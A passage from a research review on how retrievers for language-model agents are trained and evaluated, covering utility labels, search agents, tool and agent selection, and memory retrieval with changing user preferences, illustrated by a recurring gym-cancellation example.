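REPLUG's labels came directly from a reader model's results, but they led to worse answers than human labels did. The researchers tested only their own version of REPLUG in one set-up, so the result doesn't rule out training on likelihood. They suspect that these labels depend too heavily on the answers in the training data. Qwen's usefulness labels transferred better to new datasets than human labels did, but human labels worked better on the collection they came from.

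It's less clear that judging usefulness itself made the difference. Labels from Qwen's relevance step alone gave 33.5 on MS MARCO, compared with 35.3 after the usefulness step. But the usefulness step also removed more than half of the positives, so some of the gain may come from stricter selection. The labels also weren't tailored to a particular reader. Qwen wrote them, and they helped Llama as well.

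Many developers will probably choose the usefulness labels anyway because they cost less. These labels took about $339 of computing time. The researchers estimated that REPLUG's labels would cost $44,639, mostly for human-written answers, and that having people check every candidate would cost about $1.4 million.

### Should retrieval aim at utility to the model?

In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train retrievers to improve the language model's answer. Researchers settled for topical relevance as a substitute for usefulness because usefulness depends on a person's task and situation, which a search engine can't observe. But when a language model reads the results, the user normally sees only the answer, so a passage helps or harms the user only through its effect on that answer, however relevant it looks. Developers can also measure an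 answer's correctness automatically for millions of questions, which they could never do with usefulness to a person.

The experiments support much of this. Labeling by topic marks the outdated gym policy as relevant, which makes the answer worse. The results on Natural Questions also show that selection could beat even careful human annotators.

Acc is the weak point, because matching a stored answer is another benchmark proxy. A correct answer can be marked wrong because of its wording alone. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a model that is marked wrong for answering "Roosevelt" when the stored answer is "President Roosevelt".

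Stored answers also go out of date. Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive since the benchmark was written. Without a passage, the reader model gives the old name it learned in training, and Acc is 1. With the company's current page, it gives the new name and Acc is 0, so the page has a utility of −1. A retriever trained on this label would learn to avoid the correct page.

Acc also doesn't record where an answer came from. A forum post and the gym's contract have the same utility if both lead the model to answer "nothing", but the user can hold the gym only to the contract. If the model would answer "nothing" without the contract, the contract has zero utility, even though the user still needs to show the gym the waiver clause. Zhang, Bi and colleagues accept that passages can support attribution and trust without changing the answer, and leave this for future work.

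The user's situation is missing as well. For the question "What does it cost to cancel early?", the stored answer might be "$200". If the model reads the relocation clause, it could reply that members who move abroad pay nothing. Because that reply doesn't contain "$200", the clause would count as harmful for every user, including the one who is moving.

Relevance labels have similar problems. MS MARCO's editors didn't know the user's situation either, and their labels are also getting old. A defender of utility could keep the formula and replace Acc with a better measure, such as whether the gym waived the charge. That would be close to what Soergel wanted in 1976. But somebody would have to find out what happened to each user, so the measure would take more work and would no longer be automatic.

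## Experiments with search agents and retrievers trained on their behaviour

Reader utility measures how a passage affects a single answer, but an agent that gets a useless passage can rephrase its sub-query and search again. If agents usually recover this way, the retriever may only need to match topics, while the agent supplies the user's intent by choosing the queries and judging the results. It would then hardly matter whose notion of relevance the retriever learned. Researchers can test this division-of-labour view by swapping the retriever while keeping the agent and documents fixed.

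### Swapping the retriever

*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* introduces BRIGHT-PRO, a benchmark of 739 questions from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, in seven fields from biology to robotics. Experts split each question into the points a good answer has to cover, 3.7 on average, and collected passages that support each point. The main score, α-nDCG, is a version of nDCG that discounts repetition, so the second passage on the same point earns half credit, the third a quarter, and so on.

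In the ordinary test, each retriever searches once, using the whole question (131 words on average). In the agent test, GPT-5-mini writes its own queries for 175 of the questions and receives five passages per search. GPT-5 then grades the final answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer based on the experts' points and passages.

| Retriever | One search, top 25 | Agent, after one search | Agent, after three searches | Answer grade after three searches |
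|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 68.0 | 56.7 | 63.0 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 49.5 | 44.1 | 51.8 | 4.10 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 41.0 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 4.11 |
| BM25 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 51.5 | 4.12 |

The columns use different cut-offs and sets of questions, so scores are best compared within a column. BM25 came twelfth out of 13 retrievers with one search per question, nine points behind the Qwen3 bi-encoder, but the two were level when the agent wrote the queries. The paper attributes this to the concrete keywords in the agent's follow-up queries, but the gap had already closed after the first search. Much of the improvement may come from replacing a long, rambling question with a few well-chosen words.

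BM25 did even better when the agents could decide when to stop searching. GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 4.42 with BM25 and 4.43 with BGE-Reasoner, the best retriever in the single-search test. Qwen3.5-122B's answers averaged 4.01 with BM25 and 3.99 with BGE-Reasoner. Both agents needed fewer searches with BGE-Reasoner, 5.1 instead of 5.7 for GPT-5-mini and 4.1 instead of 5.2 for Qwen3.5-122B.

This is decent evidence for the division-of-labour view, but the grades may be too coarse to show what a better retriever adds. After three searches, the average grades for all ten retrievers in the agent test were between 4.07 and 4.31. The agents may also have known much of the material already.

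Rephrasing a query doesn't always help, either. In some of the paper's runs with its own retriever, RTriever-4B, GPT-5-mini kept getting the same passages back. In one, 12 searches returned 60 results but only 28 different documents, and missed the two most important points. In another, the agent searched 13 times for documentation of a robotics plugin, found neither of the labelled documents, and wrongly concluded that the plugin was obsolete.

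BrowseComp-Plus is much less favourable to BM25. GPT-5's gain of 14 points from a better retriever was typical. Chen and colleagues also report that replacing BM25 with the largest Qwen3 bi-encoder raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 49.3% to 63.5% and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 14.3% to 36.8%. These agents could rephrase their queries without limit, and o3 searched about 25 times per question.

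The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Somebody on StackExchange might describe the experience of learning a word and then seeing it everywhere. An agent that knows this as the Baader–Meinhof phenomenon can search for the name, and BM25 will find documents that use it. BrowseComp-Plus questions describe a person or thing through obscure clues, and the agent has to find the name. It therefore has to search by description, without knowing which words the document uses.

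The gym example is closer to StackExchange. An agent that remembers the move abroad can follow "gym cancellation policy" with "termination charge relocate abroad", and BM25 will find the clause easily. But the agent has to suspect that moving makes a difference. If the first search returns a policy page with a clear price, the agent may have no reason to search again.

### Searching without a trained retriever

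An agent that supplies the intent itself may not need a trained retriever. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* tests this by giving agents a terminal and the raw files of BrowseComp-Plus. The agents search mainly with commands such as grep, which finds exact strings or patterns, and then read the text around each match.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the questions using a terminal, compared with 69.0% using the largest Qwen3 bi-encoder, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The agent with the terminal answered 176 questions that the agent with the retriever missed, and missed 76 that the agent with the retriever answered.

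Better searching explains only part of this. In 142 of the 176 questions, the agent failed even though the retriever had returned at least one gold document (one that contains the answer), and in 59 the retriever had returned all of them. In a smaller test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4 nano, the agent with the terminal came across only 28% of the gold documents but answered 73% of the questions correctly, while the agent with the retriever came across 57% and answered 45% correctly. The terminal agent still answered 61% correctly when it could use only grep and a command for reading files.

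So a large part of the gain seems to come from reading. An agent with a terminal can check an exact phrase, look at the lines around it and search the same file again, while a retriever returns a ranked list of excerpts. The software around the agents also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the retriever. It does show that higher recall of labelled documents doesn't always lead to better answers.

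Direct search gets much worse as the collection grows. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* added unrelated web pages to the original 100,000 documents and reran 100 questions with Sonnet 4.6. At 200,000 documents, accuracy had dropped by 13.6 points and the agent needed 87 tool calls per question instead of 39. At 400,000, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs hit the limit on tool calls. The web collection in *CORE* is more than a thousand times larger than that. At this scale, a retrieval component has to narrow down the documents first, and the agent can read only the ones it selects as relevant.

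### Intent that never reaches the retriever

An agent that understands its task can still write a sub-query that doesn't reflect it. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BrowseComp-Plus. An agent is looking for a musician who won a certain award and produced a track in the back room of a small studio. The track's genre is known for its "euphoric finale". The agent's eighth sub-query is "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which a standard retriever matches to video game studios. Just before searching, though, the agent had written that it was looking for a composer, the award was a Grammy, and the genre was probably progressive house.

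AgentIR passes this reasoning to the retriever along with the sub-query. Chen and colleagues trained the 4B Qwen3 bi-encoder on 5,238 pairs of reasoning and sub-query. With the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 48.7% to 66.3%, and the number of searches fell from 31 to 26. Accuracy reached only 55.7% when a language model instead reranked the original retriever's top 20 results. AgentIR also raised accuracy by 14 and 19 points for two other agents whose behaviour it was not trained on.

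This is strong evidence against the simple version of the division-of-labour view. Giving the retriever the intent improved the search a great deal, even though the agent already had it. Some of the gain comes from training, though, because the labels were made with unusually full information. A language model saw the full question and its correct answer, then chose each positive from candidates that included documents already known to support that answer.

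A weaker version of the view fits the results better. A retriever that matches topics or words is often enough if the agent can guess the document's vocabulary and keep searching. Even then, the best retriever depends on the questions. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi-DeepResearch with BM25 and with the smallest Qwen3 bi-encoder. BM25 scored higher on InfoSeek-Eval, a set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia (77.3% to 58.0%), but slightly lower on BrowseComp-Plus (31.1% to 32.4%).

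All these benchmarks put everything that matters into the question, so the experiments say little about intent that is missing from the request itself.

### Agentic-R: labels from the final answer

Agentic-R gets around the lack of correct answers to sub-queries by using what happens in the rest of the search. Liu and colleagues build its labels as follows:

1. The agent answers a question from an existing dataset, and the program records the trajectory.
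2. For each sub-query, the retriever fetches 20 candidate passages.
3. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the trajectory and the stored final answer and works out what the correct answer to the sub-query would have been, if it can. It then scores each candidate from 0 to 100 for relevance to the sub-query.
4. The agent returns to that point in the search and continues with just one of the candidates, until it gives a final answer. It repeats this for every candidate.
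5. The program ranks candidates that led to the correct final answer above those that didn't, and uses the relevance score to break ties.
6. The top candidate becomes the positive if it led to the correct answer and scored at least 60. Otherwise the program discards the sub-query. Most of the remaining candidates become negatives.

Suppose the user has said they are moving, and the agent's sub-query is "gym cancellation policy". If the agent reads the general policy or the shop's page, it searches again and finds the waiver, but if it reads the outdated policy, it stops and reports the old fee.

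| Passage | Final answer correct | Relevance score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy page | yes | 90 | 1 |
| Relocation clause | yes | 65 | 2 |
| Shop's promotional page | yes | 5 | 3 |
| Outdated policy | no | 85 | 4 |

The method correctly ranks the outdated policy last, despite its high relevance score, because it misled the agent. It handles the relocation clause less well. The agent could recover from a less useful passage, so the final answer doesn't distinguish the clause from the policy page. The relevance score then puts the policy page first, and the clause will probably be used as a negative example.

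The ablations are consistent with this. Removing the final-answer signal from training lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, and removing the relevance score lowered it by 1.7. When an agent recovers easily from poor results, many candidates tie on the final-answer signal, and a language model's score for topical relevance then decides between them.

After each round of retriever training, Agentic-R also trains the agent with the new retriever, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The agent's new trajectories then provide training data for the next retriever. After two rounds, the pair averaged 45.0% across seven question-answering datasets. The same agent averaged 41.7% with E5, the bi-encoder that Agentic-R started from, and 41.8% with a retriever trained by REPLUG. Agentic-R also beat the other retrievers by about two points when tested with two agents that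 had not trained with it.

Between the first and second rounds, retraining the agent added 1.9 points and retraining the retriever added another 0.9. A third round made the results slightly worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the process had converged. But each component can also learn the other's tendencies, and exact-match scores on seven benchmarks would not necessarily show that.

The gains may not extend to harder searches. In the AgentIR experiments, Agentic-R reached 44.7% on BrowseComp-Plus with Tongyi-DeepResearch, while the untuned 4B Qwen3 bi-encoder reached 48.7%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Agentic-R is built on E5, a much smaller model.

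As with eRAG, a correct final answer can give credit to a passage that contributed nothing. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, examined 9,000 questions that they used to train search agents. For 3,321 of them, the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that the agents searched didn't contain all the supporting documents. One agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, and 831 on every attempt.

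Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent was often answering from memory. Agentic-R also uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and takes some of its training questions from one of the same datasets, HotpotQA. If the agent always remembers the answer, every candidate passes, and the relevance score determines which one becomes the positive. If it remembers only sometimes, the choice depends partly on chance. The minimum score of 60 should at least keep out passages that are completely off topic.

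### NIE: labels from where the agent stopped

Companies that run search agents often have records of real searches but no reference answers to check them against. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Navigation-Informed Embeddings* (NIE), use the last document that the agent retrieves before answering as the positive training example for the user's original question. Like a click, the agent's decision to stop searching is used as a label although it was not intended as one.

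The simpler version, NIE-Stop, uses nothing else from the trajectory. NIE-Path also treats the earlier documents as hard comparisons, and for searches of four or more documents it adds a penalty when the retriever scores an earlier document too close to the next one:

penalty = average over t of max(0, s(q, dₜ) − s(q, dₜ₊₁) + 0.1 × 0.7^(T−t−1))

Here T is the number of documents in the search and s is the retriever's score. In a search of four documents, the last should score at least 0.1 higher than the third, the third 0.07 higher than the second, and the second 0.049 higher than the first. The margins are smaller between earlier documents because these may also contain evidence the agent needed.

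Shah and Ozgur trained a small bi-encoder, BGE-base, on 2,197 examples from three months of a working agent system. They tested it on 542 questions from the next three months. The test documents were different, and people had labelled the supporting evidence. The table shows recall at 20.

| Training | All questions | Questions with long searches |
|---|---|---|
| None (original BGE-base) | 72.2 | 46.7 |
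| Each sub-query paired with the document it returned | 75.9 | 51.9 |
| NIE-Stop | 76.9 | 52.3 |
| NIE-Path without the ordering penalty | 77.1 | 52.8 |
| NIE-Path | 78.0 | 55.4 |

The second row is an important control. Much of the improvement comes from training on almost any pairing from the agent's records, presumably because the retriever adapts to the subject matter. Using the stopping point raises the overall score by only one more point.

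The agents' behaviour does carry information, however. When the researchers used a random document from each search as the positive, recall on long searches was 47.1, barely above the original model's. Shuffling the order of the earlier documents reduced recall from 55.4 to 52.2, and reversing it reduced recall to 48.7.

The labels are noisy. Four annotators checked 1,000 of the stopping documents, and a document counted as correct if at least three of them found the right evidence in it. This rule is fairly strict, since a tie counts as wrong, and 26% of the documents failed it. Training still worked, probably because unrelated mistakes mostly average out, as they do with human annotators.

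### ITER: labels that change during a search

A document can stop being useful once an agent has read it, but standard retrievers don't take into account what the agent has already read. *ITER* analyses 26,482 recorded searches and finds that 55% of the documents an agent opened came back in a later search, and 44% of these reappearances were at the top of the results. From the eighth search on, only about four in ten results were new.

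Chen and colleagues changed the search tool to find out what agents would open if they saw more new material. The new version showed ten documents that it hadn't returned before and listed repeats separately, where the agent could still open them. They ran the agent on 10,000 questions with four retrievers and kept the 20,893 trajectories that ended in a correct answer. In 27% of the resulting positive examples, the agent opened a document that an earlier search had returned. An agent that skips a document may therefore open it later, so it would be a mistake to treat every skipped document as irrelevant.

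ITER labels documents separately for each search in a trajectory:

| What the agent did with the document | Label for the current search | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opened it after this search and found it useful | positive | – |
| Opened it before this search and found it useful | negative (already read) | 3 |
| Opened it before this search and found it useless | negative | 1 |
| Received it in this search and never opened it | weak negative | 0.3 |

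A language model labels each document as useful or not, based on what the agent wrote after reading it. A weight of 3 has the same effect as using a document as a negative three times as often, so it lowers the document's ideal score by log 3, or about 1.1. The retriever receives the user's question, the agent's latest reasoning, the current sub-query and all earlier sub-queries, which helps it identify the agent's current stage in the search.

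If the agent has already read the general cancellation policy, ITER's labels therefore lower that page's rank for the next sub-query, which lets the relocation clause rank higher. This is close to Harter's idea that relevance changes with every item a person reads, although the reader here is a language model.

Tongyi-DeepResearch answered 49.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a 0.6B version of ITER, and 43.7% with LRAT, an earlier retriever of the same size that also learned from which documents an agent opened. ITER beat LRAT with all six agents tested, on both BrowseComp-Plus and InfoSeek-Eval. Training ITER without using already-read documents as negatives lowered accuracy to 43.5% on BrowseComp-Plus but raised it slightly on InfoSeek-Eval, from 78.7% to 79.0%, which suggests that the value of avoiding repeats depends on the task.

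The new labels improved results much less without the extra input. When ITER received only the current sub-query, as LRAT does, it scored 45.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, not significantly better than LRAT, and exactly matched LRAT's score on InfoSeek-Eval. Here too, the retriever performed best when its input included more information about the agent's task.

### What the retriever inherits from the agent

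The formula for the ideal score applies to labels from agents as well as those from human annotators. Suppose 100 users who are moving abroad ask about cancelling, and the agent stops searching at the general policy page for 80 of them and at the relocation clause for 20. If both pages serve as negatives equally often, the ideal retriever scores the policy page log 4, or about 1.4, higher than the relocation clause. The retriever has learned this agent's habit of stopping early, so it will show the policy page first even to agents that might have kept looking.

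An agent can also stop only at documents its search tool returned, so the old retriever's biases affect the new labels, much as position bias affects clicks. ITER probably reduces this problem by collecting its data with four different retrievers.

Some inherited habits are less obvious. ITER gives more weight to examples in which the agent wrote more after opening the document. An example where the agent wrote a median amount gets half the maximum weight before rescaling, and one where it wrote twice as much gets three quarters. In the earlier LRAT study, agents wrote more about useful documents, but an agent might also write more because a document is confusing.

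Discarding trajectories with wrong answers, as AgentIR and ITER do, removes some bad habits but not those that still lead to the stored answer, such as preferring a forum post to the contract it quotes. This filtering also requires stored answers, which a company's records of real searches usually lack. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that NIE can reproduce an agent's tendency to stop too soon or to repeatedly miss the same kind of evidence.

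### What independent labels rule out

When a retriever is trained on an agent's choices and tested on more of them, a high score may mean only that it predicts the agent well. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a bi-encoder on the passages an agent kept as evidence. On held-out topics, nDCG for predicting the agent's choices rose from 0.751 to 0.793. On 22 topics from the previous year's track, nDCG against separate relevance judgments rose only from 0.713 to 0.720. The second test is small and differs from the first in other ways, but most of the measured improvement may be better imitation of the agent.

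NIE's evaluation avoids this problem because people labelled the supporting evidence and the agent's stopping points played no part in scoring. The gain from 72.2 to 78.0 therefore can't come merely from copying the agent's choices, including the wrong ones. The retriever also improved by 1.9 points of nDCG on HotpotQA, so the benefit isn't limited to one company's documents.

But the test questions came from the same kind of workflow as the training data, and the labels mark which documents support a curated answer. Tests with these labels can show that the retriever finds more of that evidence, but not that the answer suits the person who asked. Recall also doesn't account for any misleading documents that the retriever ranks alongside the evidence. And the experiment measured only retrieval, not whether an agent gives better answers with the new retriever.

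Labels checked by people can still depend on a model. For BrowseComp-Plus, o3 searched the web for documents that supported each known answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them. If o3's documents were insufficient, the students looked for others. They had no reason to look if o3's documents were sufficient, so another page that supports the same answer may be unlabelled. Labelled documents are unlikely to be useless because people checked them, but o3's searches strongly influenced which useful documents got labels.

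People may also want something that evidence labels don't measure. In the 2026 TREC evaluation, Zendel and colleagues entered two systems that used the same retriever but different language models and workflows. On the first 17 topics, one system covered 89% of the points that a good report should contain and the other covered 82%. Human assessors comparing the reports side by side preferred the lower-coverage system's report on 13 of the 17 topics. That system's reports were shorter and easier to read, but Zendel and colleagues couldn't establish that this was why assessors preferred them. On 25 further topics, with different instructions, assessors favoured the higher-coverage system, but the preference was not statistically significant.

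## Tests of memory and tool retrieval

The agent's own memory might include the fact that this user is moving abroad, which no page on the gym's website mentions. Many agents store what users tell them, along with lessons from earlier tasks, and search these records much as they search documents. They also search catalogues of software tools and of other agents that could take over part of a task.

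Similar wording is a weak guide in these searches because the agent needs something it can act on. To cancel the gym membership, it may need a tool that sends registered letters, and that tool's description probably doesn't mention gyms or cancellations. Ai (2027), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, distinguishes three kinds of match. A fact has to match in content, a skill has to apply to the current task, and a preference has to hold for this person in this situation. Most of the training data described earlier teaches only the first kind.

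### Choosing tools

In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged more than 30 datasets into ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools. The tasks share few words with the descriptions of the right tools. Their overlap is 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for the queries and passages in MS MARCO. The table shows nDCG over the top ten tools, as a percentage. The rerankers reorder the results of NV-Embed-v1.

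| Model | Type | Task only | Task plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 22.3 | 36.5 |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | bi-encoder | 17.8 | 25.7 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | bi-encoder | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| monoT5, trained on MS MARCO | reranker | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | reranker | 35.5 | 47.5 |

Contriever did worse than BM25, and reranking NV-Embed-v1's results with monoT5 made their order worse. Contriever and monoT5 had both learned relevance from MS MARCO, where a passage is relevant if it answers the question.

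The instructions helped every model in the table, but GPT-4o could see the correct tools when it wrote them. One instruction describes tools that turn audio into accurate transcriptions. BM25 gained 14 points, so much of the benefit probably comes from adding words that also appear in the tools' descriptions. An agent can write an instruction like this only if it already knows what kind of tool it needs.

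Poor retrieval also hurt the agents' performance. On one part of an older benchmark, ToolBench, GPT-3.5 passed 62.0% of the tasks when given the officially labelled tools and 50.6% when given tools retrieved by a bi-encoder. Current agents may perform better with poorly selected tools.

ToolRet's labels leave out some suitable tools. For a task that asks for historical events on a given date, the collection contains five suitable tools, but only one is labelled. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for equivalents to the labelled tools in 7,360 of ToolRet's tasks. They split each task into steps, one per labelled tool, and for 67.9% of the steps they found at least one other tool that would work.

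They then gave retrievers credit for any valid combination of tools. The average nDCG of the 4B Qwen3 bi-encoder rose from 44.9 to 53.3, and that of a version trained to retrieve tools rose from 52.0 to 57.1. Scores could not fall, because the original combination still counted, so the gap between the two models is more informative. It shrank from 7.2 points to 3.8, which suggests that nearly half of the apparent benefit of training may have come from learning which of several equivalent tools the benchmark counted as correct.

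Shi and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that similar tools often differ in ways that matter. For example, a search for news in Chinese works better with a tool that has a language setting. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge which tools were equivalent from their documentation, without running them, so some of these equivalents might fail in practice.

### Choosing other agents

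In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) judged relevance by running the candidate agents. They collected 9,759 agents from public platforms such as the GPT Store and generated 2,952 concrete tasks from the agents' documentation. For each task they ran 20 agents, and a language model scored each result from 1 to 5. An agent counts as relevant if it scored at least 4, regardless of its description. The benchmark also has 259 broad goals, and an agent's relevance to each goal depends on its results across about ten concrete tasks.

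On the concrete tasks, the best retriever, which was built for tools, had an nDCG of 37.5% over the top five results. BM25 had 32.4%, and the 8B Qwen bi-encoder had 25.3%. On the broad goals, no retriever exceeded 23.1%. Reranking was easier, because the rerankers only ordered 20 agents chosen for their good results. On the concrete tasks, the best reranker scored 64.6%, a random order 51.0%, and one small cross-encoder 48.1%.

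Testing candidate agents before ranking them helped surprisingly little. Wu and colleagues ran the agents on short test tasks and gave the responses to four rerankers as input. Three rerankers improved by less than one point, and GPT-5.2 dropped by 1.7 points.

Descriptions still influence these labels. A mix of BM25, a bi-encoder called BGE and the tool retriever chose which 20 agents to run, mostly by their descriptions. On the concrete tasks, the tool retriever came first out of 13 retrievers, BM25 third and BGE fourth. This may partly be because agents they overlooked were not run and so could not be labelled as successful. In the ranking labels, an agent that succeeds at something its documentation doesn't mention also gets less credit, such as half, because Wu and colleagues consider such successes less reliable.

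### Retrieving lessons for the next step

*InsightEmb* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a relevant lesson as one that brings the agent closer to its goal from its current state. For example, one task in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, is to put a hot potato in the fridge. A lesson about heating food matches the topic, but an agent that hasn't found the potato yet first needs a lesson about where to look.

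The 4B Qwen3 bi-encoder was trained on this definition using only mathematics problems. A language model wrote general lessons from several attempts at each problem. A lesson became a positive example for a problem if adding it to the prompt improved the solve rate, and a negative example if it didn't. A second training stage matched problems to solved problems with a similar structure.

The researchers then had a small agent, Qwen3-8B, act in three text environments with one retrieved lesson at each step. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld consists of science experiments. The lessons came either in bundles or as single rules. The table shows average task scores for WebShop and success rates for the other two environments, in per cent.

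| Lessons | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 31.0 | 2.4 |
| Bundles, original bi-encoder | 54.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Bundles, InsightEmb | 60.7 | 31.7 | 8.0 |
| Single rules, original bi-encoder | 55.0 | 28.3 | 7.4 |
| Single rules, InsightEmb | 59.3 | 32.1 | 10.2 |

The WebShop results show that a lesson on the right topic can still do a lot of harm. Bundles from the original bi-encoder cut the score by about 40%, and InsightEmb did little more than restore it. The gain on ALFWorld is clearer but not large. The percentages are consistent with a test of 140 games, which would mean the agent won nine more games with InsightEmb's bundles than with the original bi-encoder's.

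Training on mathematics still helped with household chores, which is impressive. InsightEmb even beat a retriever trained on ALFWorld, which reached 57.9%. But the labels are noisy. The researchers tried each lesson only once on each problem, so a lucky attempt could give a useless lesson a positive label.

### Relevant memories that don't add up to an answer

Suppose the user mentioned the move in May and had said a year earlier which version of the gym's contract they signed. The agent may need both memories to know whether the waiver applies. A retriever that scores each memory separately could return five messages about the move and none about the contract.

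Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, tested a memory system called NEMORI on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. NEMORI had stored nearly everything, so storage was not the main problem, but it retrieved all the labelled evidence for only 68.8% of the questions. When it did, about 93% of the answers were correct.

The researchers' own system, QEMem, first identifies what information a question requires and writes several queries. It searches summaries, extracted facts and the original messages, then organizes the findings into cards with quotations and sources. If the language model judges the evidence insufficient, the system searches again for what is missing. With Claude Opus 4.5, QEMem answered 91.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for NEMORI.

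About half of that gain is possible without judging whether the evidence is sufficient, since ordinary retrieval reached 85.7% when it could pass on as much text as QEMem did. Writing several queries and searching all three kinds of memory raised this to 90.9%, the cards made almost no difference, and the check for missing evidence added 0.8 points. The check triggered another search for only 131 questions, but it raised accuracy on those from 61.8% to 71.0%.

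### A preference that the user has changed

Suppose in January the user told the agent, "If a cancellation fee is under $250, just pay it." In May, while planning the move, the user said, "Money is tight, so ask me before you spend anything." In June the user asks the agent to cancel the gym membership, and the agent searches its memory for "cancellation fee preference".

The January memory matches the query almost word for word, while the May memory doesn't mention fees or cancelling. A retriever that matches topics will probably rank the January memory first, and an annotator who saw only the query would agree. The agent finds a $200 charge, pays it and closes the membership.

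*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested a simpler version of this problem with 468 public facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The old and new statements both name the cyclist, so similarity barely helps to choose between them. A bi-encoder returned an outdated statement first for 53.0% of the questions.

Putting the newer of the top two results first reduced this to 4.9%, but the reader model still received the old statements among its five results. Without dates in the text, Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%.

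A controlled comparison by Murshed shows how much lower-ranked results matter. It used two memories that returned the same top result for every question, but one overwrote old statements when new ones arrived and the other kept them. Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly with the memory that overwrote old statements and 32.7% with the one that kept them. When the text included dates, Qwen scored 98.3% with both.

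Dates are an easy remedy, but they help only if the agent also retrieves the new statement, and it may often fail to do so when the statement is a preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) studies how users want an assistant to deal with them, such as whether it should contact them about something. It reports that retrieval returned which tasks earlier sessions had covered, with whom and when, but rarely the preferences users had stated in those sessions, even though the preferences were in the store.

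Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, propose scoring each memory c by how much it raises the probability of the reference answer a to a query q:

score(c) = log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q)

Suppose the reference answer is "ask before paying", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 with no memories, 0.8 with the May memory and 0.05 with the January one. The May memory then scores log 4, or about 1.4, and the January memory scores about −1.4.

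No reference answer exists when the agent is in use, so the method trains a model to predict which memories would score well. To save time, it applies that model only to memories that pass a first filter, which ranks them by log p(q | c) − log p(q). A retriever trained on queries written by a language model ideally learns the same ranking. A memory about cancellation fees makes a query about cancellation fees more likely, so the filter ranks such memories higher and could drop the May memory.

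Even so, the method averaged 84.9% on four multiple-choice benchmarks with Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 65.6% for the best existing memory system tested. Some of the gain may come from training on other questions from the same benchmarks, which also taught the model to answer questions of that kind.

### Whose definition of completion?

In the gym case, the agent's records would show a completed task, which complicates an otherwise attractive argument by Ai. Ai argues that researchers settled for relevance as a proxy because a search engine can't detect whether a person finished the report or booked the trip. When an agent uses the results, developers can see which memories it retrieved, whether its next action changed and whether the task succeeded. They can also rerun the task with a different memory. Ai calls this the "observability inversion" and concludes that topical relevance is less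 informative on its own, while retrieval measures become a way to diagnose failures.

Ai adds the caveats that a strong agent can succeed despite a bad memory, and that a failure doesn't reveal whether the agent stored the wrong thing, failed to retrieve the right one or misused it. A more basic difficulty than explaining an outcome is deciding what counts as success, which the experiments above did in different ways.

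| Experiment | What counted as success | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A score of at least 4 out of 5 | A language model |
| Chung and colleagues, training | Solving a mathematics problem | The known solution |
| Chung and colleagues, WebShop | Buying a product with the requested features | The simulated shop's scoring rules |
| Li and colleagues | A correct answer about a conversation | A language model |
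| Qin and colleagues | Choosing the right option out of four | The benchmark's answer |

None of these tasks came from a person who could say whether the result was what they wanted. Wu and colleagues checked their language model against three human annotators on 500 runs and found very high agreement (a kappa of 0.93), but the annotators were also judging tasks that weren't their own.

For some tasks this hardly matters. If the task is to put a potato in the fridge, the request states the whole goal, and the potato either ends up there or doesn't. Observing the outcome is then clearly better than labelling lessons by topic, because topic labels would not have revealed the damage on WebShop.

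The gym task is different because the request leaves out part of the goal. Suppose a developer counts a closed membership as success and reruns the task without the January memory. The agent finds the charge, has no permission to pay it and stops to ask the user. The run counts as a failure because the membership is still open when it ends. The memory's utility is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and a retriever trained on such comparisons would learn to return it.

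The developer could instead define success as closing the membership without paying. That would fix the June case, but it would have been wrong in January, when the same user preferred to pay. The right definition depends on the user's current preference, which the agent was searching its memory to find.

Benchmarks for changed preferences avoid this problem by specifying which preference is current. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), for instance, instructs its judge to treat following the newer preference as correct. That is a sensible default, but the May instruction might have covered only the cost of the move, or lapsed when the user found a new job. Ai suggests applying a correction as narrowly as possible until repeated evidence supports a wider reading. Under that rule, an agent might decide that an instruction given while planning the move doesn't apply to the gym, and pay the fee after all.

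A correction from the user would be better evidence than any of these rules, and Ai wants people to be able to see, correct and delete what an agent remembers about them. But the user has to notice the mistake first, and they may not see the $200 charge until their next bank statement, weeks after the agent recorded the task as done.

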